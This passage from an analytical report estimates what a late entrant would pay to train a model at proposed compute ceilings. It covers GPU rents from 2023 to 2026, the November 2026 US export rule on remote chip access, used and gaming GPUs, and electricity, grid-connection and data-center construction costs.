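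The two medians come from different sets of providers, and the reserved median mixes contracts of different lengths, so actual quotes could change the comparison. Still, a single 100-day run uses only 27% of a one-year reservation. At these prices, 290 H100s would cost $2.7 million on demand for 100 days and $8.3 million on a one-year reservation. The developer could instead reserve 110 H100s for a year for $3.1 million, finish the run in nine months and have three months left for experiments.

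It is hard to find 290 connected H100s on demand. In the spring of 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 for a customer, because half the providers it asked had sold out. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. A late entrant may have to sign a long contract because nothing else is available.

### Rents from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the most useful series for contracts. It gives the middle half of the one-year H100 prices that buyers and sellers reported.

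| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

From early 2023 to October 2025 the rent fell about 21% a year, a little slower than the 27% annual fall in the cost of an operation that hardware progress of 37% a year would imply. The rent then rose 41% in six months, raising the cost of the GPU-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP from $12 million to $17 million. Hardware progress at 37% a year would take about 13 months to cancel that increase.

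In April, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract was the highest in about two years, but still a fifth lower than in early 2023. CNAS wrote in May that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, which is true of one-year contracts only in comparison with mid-2024 and later.

In Sarı's posted prices, rents for the newest chips appear to have risen more than rents for older ones. The median for a group that includes the B200 and B300 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For a group that includes the A100, H100 and H200, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These growth rates are unreliable because both groups contain some cheap gaming or graphics cards, which pull the medians down, and because the providers and models on the market changed. In November 2026, the median was $1.94 for the A100 alone, $4.61 for the H200 and $7.99 for the B200.

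### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Before late 2025 most people in the business expected H100 rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were arriving and do the same work for less. Customers should have moved to the cheaper option until owners of H100s cut their prices. In a market with plenty of both chips, the rent of an old one can't stay far above this level:

rent of old chip ≈ rent of new chip × (speed of old chip / speed of new chip)

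However, the new chip's rent can differ a lot from the cost of owning it. The number of chips in data centers is almost fixed for months at a time, so when demand exceeds supply, the rent rises until enough customers give up, regardless of what the chips cost to make. An H100 in constant use costs its owner about $1.62 an hour over five years. Its rent can stay well above that in a shortage. It can also fall below that in a glut, because the owner has already bought the chip and still earns something as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and staff.

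Demand for rented compute rose sharply in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to AI agents, which work through long tasks and generate far more text than chatbots, and to image and video generation. It thinks the work is often worth five to ten times what customers pay for it, so rents would have to rise a lot before many customers stopped paying.

Supply tightened at the same time. Higher memory prices led server makers to raise prices by even more, and some neoclouds postponed new clusters because they no longer expected a good return. Leading AI companies also renewed their contracts on old H100s, some for four more years, which kept those chips off the market. By the time SemiAnalysis wrote, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

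The B300 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but Sarı's on-demand price for it is 2.4 times as high, so someone renting by the hour pays about the same per operation on either chip. The reserved price is only 1.5 times as high, which makes each operation about a third cheaper on the B300. Better hardware has therefore so far lowered costs mainly for customers who can commit to longer rentals.

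High rents encourage companies to build more data centers and order more chips, so over a decade the cost of hardware should determine the rent. But CNAS reports that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and it expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026. A late entrant that needs a cluster next spring therefore has to pay the market price.

### Have falling AI shares reached rents?

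AI companies' shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose over the year while the price customers pay for AI output plunged. Cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed that price down. Customers used more AI, but their spending on it slowed, most of all among the heaviest users. If AI companies earn less from each chip, they should eventually be willing to pay less rent for it.

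By late November there were signs of this, mostly at the expensive end of the market. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described a sudden surplus of servers and reported that brokers thought some startups had committed to more than they needed. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

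EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300 fell to $10.85 an hour in the week to November 28, while two older chips became more expensive to rent. The H100 rose 2.1% to $2.95 and the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88. One week of prices is weak evidence, and jumps as large as the H200's suggest a thin market. If B300 rents keep falling, H100 rents will probably fall too, because customers can switch.

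Share prices are a poor predictor of future rents. In the spring, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius were near their recent lows while the rents those companies charged were rising fast.

### Training on someone else's cluster abroad

A state with no large data center can rent one in another country. In 2023, for example, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. The model has 180 billion weights and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the lowest proposed ceiling.

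Renting saves a newcomer most of the upfront capital. Buying 2,900 H100s with servers and networking, enough for a 100-day run at 10^25 FLOP, would cost about $150 million. Renting the same number for a year at April's rate of $2.40 per GPU-hour would cost $61 million, of which the customer would typically pay about $15 million in advance. The customer also wouldn't have to construct a building or wait for a grid connection. In the spring of 2026, however, customers who wanted to rent new Blackwell chips still had to wait until June or July.

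The provider also supplies people who know how to keep a cluster working. A customer can pay the provider to do more of the work, or rent bare machines and run everything itself, as the leading AI companies often do to get more out of the hardware. The customer still needs the skill to train a model. The Falcon team had to write its own software to split the work across thousands of chips, because the links between Amazon's machines were slower than those in a purpose-built supercomputer.

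The chips in a training run constantly exchange results over those links, so 290 H100s scattered across several providers are no substitute for 290 in one cluster. The newcomer should therefore ask each supplier about the size of its largest connected block, and test it, before comparing hourly prices.

### What US law allows

Until November 2026, US export controls did not cover cloud rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center could lawfully rent chips to a foreign company even if shipping the same chips to that company's country would have required a license.

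The bureau changed this with an interim rule that took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems without a license.

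According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which weights speed by bit width, as Epoch AI's chip comparisons do. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days but would need nearly 13 months for 10^25 FLOP. This rule alone therefore doesn't stop a Chinese late entrant from renting enough computing to reach MIRI's ceiling. But it blocks runs of 10^25 FLOP or more on any reasonable schedule, unless the supplier gets a license. Cheaper hardware won't change that, because the threshold limits total computing speed regardless of price.

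Data centers and chip exporters must now check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. This duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later begins renting a significant volume of compute to a company owned or controlled from a listed country, its owner or operator must then get a license.

The effect on a late entrant elsewhere depends on the country. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Brazilian developer may therefore find it easier to rent from an American company's data center in Brazil than to import its own chips.

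Late entrants that the rule doesn't target might benefit for a while. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule had delayed or canceled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Providers that lose Chinese customers will look for others, and Parekh expects some of the capacity to go to American AI companies first.

### The risk of being cut off

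Under the rule, a renter can quickly lose access to its chips. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license or face export restrictions themselves. A 100-day training run that started the day the rule took effect would not finish before the deadline.

US limits on computing may already be delaying some Chinese developers' models. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. It links both possible delays to the limits. Nvidia has also asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which could leave local renters short of new chips even if they have no connection with China.

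The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the five that need a license for chip shipments, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule is still provisional, and companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027, so its threshold and exemptions may change.

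Renting compute outside the United States does little to avoid the new license requirement. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that it still covers American chips after a foreign company has built them into its own servers. A European or Gulf provider that rents out Nvidia chips would have to follow the same rule as an American one.

A renter can also lose its cluster for commercial reasons. In a shortage, providers can choose their customers, ask for more money in advance and decide when a contract starts. A state that rents chips for one year may lose them at renewal to an AI company that has offered to rent them for four years.

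Regular backups limit the damage. If the developer keeps copies of the model's weights and the training software's other records outside the provider's data center, it can continue the run on another cluster instead of starting again. It still has to find that cluster and may have to adapt its software to different chips. A longer contract protects the developer from being outbid, but not from a change in US law.

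## Used data-center GPUs and consumer graphics cards

A developer that owns its chips can't lose them when a rental contract ends. The obstacle is the upfront price, about $15 million for the 290 new H100s that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Used A100s, from the generation before the H100, could do the same run for about $6 million in hardware. Over their remaining life, though, an operation using them is no cheaper than one using the newest chips. Gaming cards cost more than used A100s for a run of this size, despite their low price per card.

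### Resale prices in 2026

Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster entirely from secondhand parts, which they describe in *DumpsterCluster* (2026). In March 2026 they found used H100s for $18,500, 80 GB A100s for $5,800 and 40 GB A100s for $1,900. Barkr, a company that values GPUs for lenders, gives much higher prices in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), as does Philpot in *Used GPUs for AI*. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* shows sample prices from a trading platform.

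| Source | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, March | $1,900 (40 GB), $5,800 (80 GB) | $18,500 |
| Philpot, early 2026 | $7,800 (40 GB) to $18,900 (80 GB) | $19,000–22,500, including the server |
| Barkr, April | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 |
| Stoa, undated | $9,490 | $25,860 |

Some of these are asking prices, and Philpot notes that private or distressed sales can close at much lower prices. Prices also vary by location. In China, five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

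For a training run, the most relevant offer is a whole cluster. In October a reseller listed 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026) reports that the price includes servers with processors, memory and network cards, which a buyer of loose GPUs would have to find separately.

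### How long the chips last

Large owners keep GPUs longer than Nvidia's release schedule suggests. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google retired its last P100s after nine years and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Neither company retired them because the chips had stopped working. GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer are used intensively for five to six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

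There is more disagreement about how long a chip stays worth running. The investor Michael Burry argues that cloud companies exaggerate chips' useful life by spreading their cost over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half.

A commonly quoted failure rate for H100s, 9% a year, is misleading because it counts interruptions to training. Most of the faults that cause them need only a restart. The figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, where faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli instead counts the cards replaced in Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois, and finds rates of 0.36% a year for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, though only six cards failed in all.

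There is little evidence that the failure rate climbs steeply with age. Cao and colleagues ran 128 used V100s for a year and lost one GPU, or 0.8%. They had stress-tested the cards first and rejected the weak ones, so a buyer who screens less carefully could see more failures. Five processors and two network cards also failed, and 50 other incidents needed only a reset.

Interruptions are a bigger problem than dead cards, because one fault can stop a whole training run. Meta had 419 unplanned stoppages from all causes. At the same rate per chip, 930 GPUs would have one every two or three days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Delta's records that large systems need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures.

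Loss of software support may end a chip's useful life before it wears out. Nvidia dropped the V100 from new versions of CUDA in 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. On the same schedule, the A100 would lose support in 2028, although older versions of CUDA would still run on it.

### Why no flood of cheap chips arrived

Nvidia shipped more than three million data-center GPUs in 2023. If their owners had replaced them after three years, as Cao and colleagues assume is typical, a large number would have come up for sale in 2026. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that each new generation lowers the resale price of older chips, and that a glut could make prices collapse.

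The owners kept their chips because customers still wanted them. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes part of older GPUs' lasting value to demand for running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware.

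Some owners couldn't have sold anyway. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and two other GPU cloud companies have loan agreements that forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Data-center space with power is also scarce, so a chip that is already installed and running is worth more than the same chip in a warehouse.

Barkr's index of resale prices, which adjusts for the mix of models, reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its level in July 2024. By September, used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price, according to Silicon Data figures in 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026).

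The flood may only be late. Philpot expects the chips that companies are installing now to reach the used market in 2028–2030. The V100 shows how far prices can fall, from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues fit this curve to the price of the 40-gigabyte A100, where *t* is months since launch:

P(t) = $12,000 × e^(−(t/61.7)^4.66)

Extending the curve to May 2027 gives a price below $200. That figure is one extreme, not a forecast of the market, because the curve is based on only a handful of eBay prices, and contracts like CoreWeave's point to higher prices.

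### What a used A100 saves

The A100's 16-bit peak is 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a third of the H100's and an eighth of the GB300's. At 40% utilization, performing 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 930 A100s, 290 H100s or 116 GB300s. The table compares only their hardware and electricity costs, with electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The figures are based on the assumptions that used chips work for three more years, new ones work for five, and both are worth nothing afterward. The power figures are rough and include cooling.

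| Chip | Price per GPU, with server | Power per GPU | Hardware for the 100-day run | Cost of 10^24 FLOP if always busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used A100 (eBay cluster) | $6,200 | 1.0 kW | $5.7 million | $700,000 |
| Used H100 (Philpot's midpoint) | $20,600 | 1.5 kW | $6.0 million | $630,000 |
| New GB300, $3.99 million a rack | $55,400 | 2.1 kW | $6.4 million | $400,000 |
| New GB300, $6.5 million a rack | $90,300 | 2.1 kW | $10.5 million | $620,000 |

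The lower GB300 price is Morgan Stanley's estimate, and the higher one is HardverFokusz.hu's maximum for a rack. Used A100s save a buyer 10% upfront against the lower price, equal to about four months of hardware progress at 37% a year. Against the higher price, they save 45%, or nearly two years of progress. But at either price, a GB300 that stays busy for five years costs less per operation than the A100s. If the A100s also lasted five years, their cost would fall to about $490,000, between the two GB300 figures.

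Electricity limits how much used A100s can save. They use about $180,000 of it for 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times as much as the GB300s, and need four times the power supply and cooling. Used H100s are probably the better purchase, because they cost almost the same upfront as A100s and avoid much of the extra power and cooling. Renting A100s instead of H100s saves nothing, since they cost half as much per hour but do only a third of the work.

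A100s can handle runs of this size. Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP on up to 4,096 of them, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000, using roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the eBay cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in 97 days. Its buyer would need nearly 10 megawatts of power and would pay three times the $19 million cost of renting H100s, but would own the cluster afterward.

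### Gaming cards on paper

Nvidia's top Blackwell gaming card, the RTX 5090, offers far more arithmetic per dollar than an H100. The figures below use Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090's launch price, and Epoch AI's 2025 price for the H100.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak for training | 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Link to other cards in the server | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
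| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W |
| Price | $2,000 | $26,000 |

At these prices, the RTX 5090 has 2.8 times the peak speed per dollar, but few buyers get the launch price. The card's memory comes from the same three companies that make HBM, and as memory ran short, retailers were often asking more than $3,000 by early 2026. At $3,500, the advantage falls to 1.6 times. James also reports that Chinese buyers have been converting gaming GPUs for other work.

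Nvidia's license for its gaming-card drivers forbids their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. Small cloud providers rent the cards out anyway. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists 39 RTX 5090 offers on one marketplace in mid-November, typically at $0.67 an hour. A government or a large company would have more reason to worry about violating the license.

### Why small cards waste more of their speed

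The common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, so one RTX 5090 can train a model of at most 2 billion weights this way. To use 10^24 FLOP, a model that small would have to be trained on 83 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was. A model of a more sensible size has to be split over many cards.

One way to split it is a pipeline, in which each card holds a few layers of the network and passes its results to the next. Cards at the end sit idle while the first data comes through, and cards at the start sit idle while the last data drains out. With *p* cards and a batch of text divided into *m* pieces, the idle share is

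(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Training a model with 70 billion weights takes the memory of at least 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s. If the GPUs run as a pipeline and each batch is split into 64 micro-batches, the H100s are idle 17% of the time and the RTX 5090s 35%.

The network links add a second loss. A large cluster trains many copies of the model on different text, and after each batch the copies average their adjustments to the weights. Suppose 2,760 RTX 5090s hold 79 copies, and the eight cards in each server share a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection. Each card has to send about 8 gigabytes, so the exchange takes about 5 seconds, while the calculation for a batch of 4 million tokens would take only 7 seconds at 40% utilization. On 290 H100s, each with its own 400-gigabit connection, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds and the calculation nearly 15.

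Together, the longer pipeline and the slower exchange would cut utilization from 40% to about 20%. Developers can recover some of the lost utilization by exchanging data while the cards calculate, or by paying for a faster network.

Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s, which have only 16 gigabytes of memory each, produced about half as much text as an H100 for each unit of peak speed when running a finished model with 8 billion weights. With 70 billion weights, they produced about a twenty-seventh as much as eight H100s. Training depends less on memory speed than running a finished model does, so the performance loss should be smaller, but it still makes the V100, at $60, much less of a bargain than it looks.

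### The cost at 10^24 and 10^25

The estimates for the RTX 5090 assume 20% utilization, and $1,500 per card for its share of the server and network.

| Hardware | Cards for 10^24 in 100 days | Hardware and electricity | Cards for 10^25 in 100 days | Hardware and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used A100 | 930 | $5.9 million | 9,300 | $59 million |
| RTX 5090 at $2,000 | 2,760 | $10 million | 27,600 | $101 million |
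| RTX 5090 at $3,500 | 2,760 | $14 million | 27,600 | $142 million |

Even at the launch price, gaming cards cost 70% more than used A100s. If a team managed to reach 40% utilization, it would need half as many cards and pay about $5 million at the launch price, slightly less than for the A100s. Renting doesn't reliably make gaming cards cheaper either. At Sarı's median of $0.72 an hour, an operation on an RTX 5090 costs 13% less than on an H100 at the on-demand median if both reach the same utilization, but 73% more if the RTX 5090 reaches only half the H100's utilization.

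At 10^25 FLOP, the slow network becomes a bottleneck that adding cards wouldn't fix. With the same model and batch size, the run would take about 6 million batches, and the exchanges alone would last nearly a year. A batch ten times as large would cut the exchange time to about 35 days, and DeepSeek-V3 used batches of roughly that size. The developer would still have to house 27,600 cards, supply them with more than 20 megawatts, and spend at least five times what it costs to rent H100s for the same run.

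## Electricity, grid connections and buildings

Electricity makes up about 4% of the cost of a training run, so free power would lower a late entrant's costs by less than two months of hardware progress would. Getting a grid connection is much harder than paying for the power. A cluster that can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 40 megawatts, and a new data center in Germany or South Korea takes more than three years to start running. The building costs far more upfront than the electricity, but it outlasts several generations of chips.

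### The energy bill

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the equipment around it draws about as much again. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus needed 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. In a data center full of GB200s at peak load, according to Epoch AI, the rest of the server adds 53% to the GPUs' own power, equipment outside the servers adds 14% to that subtotal, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the new subtotal. The whole site draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs. At that ratio an H100 would account for 1.7 kilowatts, but older servers may have different proportions.

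At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the 700,000 GPU-hours in a 10^24 run use about 1,050 megawatt-hours, roughly what 100 American homes use in a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $84,000. A customer who rents the chips pays for it as part of the $1.9 million rent.

Published estimates of electricity's share are similar. Cottier and colleagues estimated that electricity makes up 2–6% of a model's full development cost, including staff. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, electricity comes to less than 5% of revenue under its main assumptions. The paper also cites an estimate by New Street Research, an investment firm, that the annual depreciation of chips and servers is about seven times the annual cost of electricity. For an H100 that lasts five years,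 the ratio is closer to ten.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that data centers caused up to a quarter of the increase. If a developer paid 76% more for all its electricity, a training run would cost about 3% more. Hardware progress at 37% a year would offset that in five or six weeks.

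### How much power each ceiling needs

A grid connection has to carry the cluster's peak load, even if the cluster then sits idle for the rest of the year. The figures below are for a cluster of H100s that finishes training in 100 days.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Energy | Electricity at $80 per MWh | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,050 MWh | $84,000 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | 10,500 MWh | $840,000 | 4 MW |
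| 10^26 | 105,000 MWh | $8.4 million | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | 1.05 million MWh | $84 million | 400 MW |

An existing data center can easily supply 0.4 megawatts. In its *Midyear Outlook*, the property firm CBRE tracks average rents for customers who need 250 to 500 kilowatts. Four megawatts is harder to find. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that data centers in the main US markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, of which only 1.4%, or about 150 megawatts, was vacant. A 10^26 run would need more than a quarter of that vacant capacity, and a 10^27 run would need almost three times as much as is vacant.

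Those figures probably leave out the data centers that cloud companies own. A late entrant that rents chips from a cloud company uses that company's grid connection. It needs a new connection only if it wants to own a large cluster or keep one in its home country, which in practice means at ceilings of 10^26 and above.

A developer can reduce the power it needs by training for longer. Over nine months, a 10^27 FLOP run on H100s would need about 160 megawatts instead of 400. Newer chips also reduce the power needed. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 GB200s in December 2025 and a little over 200 megawatts of computing capacity. At 40% utilization, those chips would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

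Another option is to spread the run over several sites, which combine their adjustments to the weights after each batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A state might find ten sites with 40 megawatts each more easily than one with 400, but it would need fast fiber links between them. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to splitting runs across sites.

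### How long a new site takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator typically takes to get from project approval to running chips. The dates in the third column are for a project approved in December 2026.

| Country | Months | Chips running by | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 | October 2028 | Excludes delays from the war with Iran |
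| United States | 24 | December 2028 | Faster in Texas than in California |
| United Kingdom | 34 | October 2029 | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 | More than half of recent power upgrades ran late |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 | Some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead |

These estimates are uncertain, and a government with no experience of such projects would probably take longer. They leave out planning before approval, and they include sites that avoid the grid queue by generating their own power. Projects also vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data center there. The EU plans several "AI Gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each,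 about the right size for a 10^27 run, but construction had not begun on any of them by June 2026.

A national surplus of electricity doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a grid connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty is delivering it. Area Development reports that utilities in the main US markets now commonly take two to four years to connect a site.

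Equipment shortages cause part of the delay. Large transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of transmission lines and the lower voltages customers use, took about a year to arrive before the COVID-19 pandemic. In North America they now take more than two years on average, and sometimes five. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* lists waiting times for smaller equipment, taken from a 2026 guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

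| Equipment | Wait | Price rise, December 2021 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-mounted transformers | 68–113 weeks | 29% (all transformers) |
| Generators | 60–100 weeks | 33% (with motors) |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, which controls and protects circuits | 38–63 weeks | 60% (all switchgear) |

A developer can order all of this at once, so the slowest item sets the date.

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. In the United States, getting the equipment usually takes one to two years. Turbines of 50 megawatts or more take at least two or three years, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Ostrovsky reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. That could power about 93,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26 run in a month. Nitrogen dioxide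 levels nearby spiked after the turbines arrived.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the extra expense is small compared with the value of the time it saves. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the training bill by about 4%, which seven weeks of hardware progress would offset. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for commercial operators. In their model, doubling the electricity price costs a 100-megawatt US data center $441 million over its life, while opening a year late costs $550 million. A government that wants the cluster for one training run would not lose commercial revenue from a delay, so its reason to hurry is political or military.

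Agreeing to switch off at times of peak demand might also get a developer connected sooner. According to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, US and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers cut their demand 1% of the time. That is one day in a 100-day training run, which a developer that saves its progress regularly could tolerate more easily than a company serving customers around the clock.

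Improving hardware also makes up for some of the wait for a grid connection. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so the buyer gets whatever is on sale by then. If performance per dollar improves 37% a year, a dollar will buy three times as much computation after Germany's 42-month wait. A state that couldn't afford the training run until 2030 loses nothing by waiting for a connection, provided it applies now. For a state that already has the money, the wait can determine when the run starts, even though chips replaced power as the industry's tightest constraint in 2026.

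### What the building costs

Data centers typically cost $7 million to $16 million per megawatt to build, excluding chips. The 2025 figures below come from *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. The 2026 figures are Cushman & Wakefield's, as reported by CRE Daily, TechNode Global and Ready Media's *Power Play* (2026).

| Location | 2025, millions per MW | 2026, millions per MW |
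|---|---|---|
| Japan | $15.2 (Tokyo) | $16.0 |
| Singapore | $14.5 | $14.4 |
| United States | $9.5 (Charlotte) to $13.3 (Silicon Valley) | $8.9–23.3 (includes Canada) |
| Norway | $12.4 (Oslo) | – |
| France | $10.8 (Paris) | – |
| South Korea | – | $10.6 |
| Australia | – | $7.9–12.1 |
| Taiwan | – | $6.5 |

The two firms count different things, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure inflation. Turner & Townsend's 2025 prices are for ordinary air-cooled data centers, and it found that liquid-cooled ones for AI cost 7–10% more in the United States. Cushman & Wakefield's range for the United States and Canada includes land and an allowance for unexpected costs.

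Construction costs rose in each firm's series. Turner & Townsend's cost per watt rose 5.5% in 2025. Its US figure rose 13% in 2026, more than twice the global rate, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield's cost per megawatt in the United States and Canada rose 21% between late 2024 and its 2026 guide. Over the past year, its figures rose 23% in Singapore and 21% in Japan, but only 4% in Australia.

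At $12 million per megawatt, a 40-megawatt data center costs about $480 million. The 29,000 H100s for a 10^26 run would cost about $1.5 billion with their servers and networking, so the building is roughly a quarter of the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate of 20%. At that share, a 21% rise in construction costs adds about 4% to the total project cost. About seven weeks of hardware progress would offset that increase.

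The building also stays useful after the chips are obsolete. If its $480 million cost is spread over 20 years, a 100-day run accounts for about $6.6 million, ignoring interest. That is less than the $8.4 million of electricity for the same run, and under 4% of the $190 million it would cost to rent the H100s. But a state that abandoned the data center after one run would lose the full $480 million.

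### Does electricity set a floor?

Every operation takes some energy, so even if chips were free, a training run would still cost as much as its electricity. This minimum cost would soon matter if chips kept getting cheaper but not more efficient, but so far energy efficiency has improved almost as fast as performance per dollar. Pilz and colleagues found that operations per second per watt in the leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 25% to 43%). Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 40% for leading chips alone.

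The next table projects the $1.9 million cost of a 10^24 run ten years ahead. It assumes that electricity stays at $80 per MWh and that all other costs fall as fast as the price of chip performance. The second assumption is optimistic, since buildings and technicians are unlikely to get cheaper that quickly.

| Yearly gain per dollar | Yearly gain per watt | Bill after ten years | Electricity's share |
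|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 34% | $82,000 | 5% |
| 49% | 40% | $37,000 | 8% |
| 49% | 34% | $38,000 | 12% |
| 37% | None | $162,000 | 52% |

Electricity's share grows in all four cases but becomes a serious obstacle only in the last, where efficiency stops improving. The bill would then be about twice as large as with normal efficiency gains, a delay of roughly two years. If performance per dollar improved 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, and efficiency only 25%, the bottom of Pilz and colleagues' interval, electricity's share would reach about 44%. That share would be large because everything else had become so cheap, with the whole bill only about $20,000.

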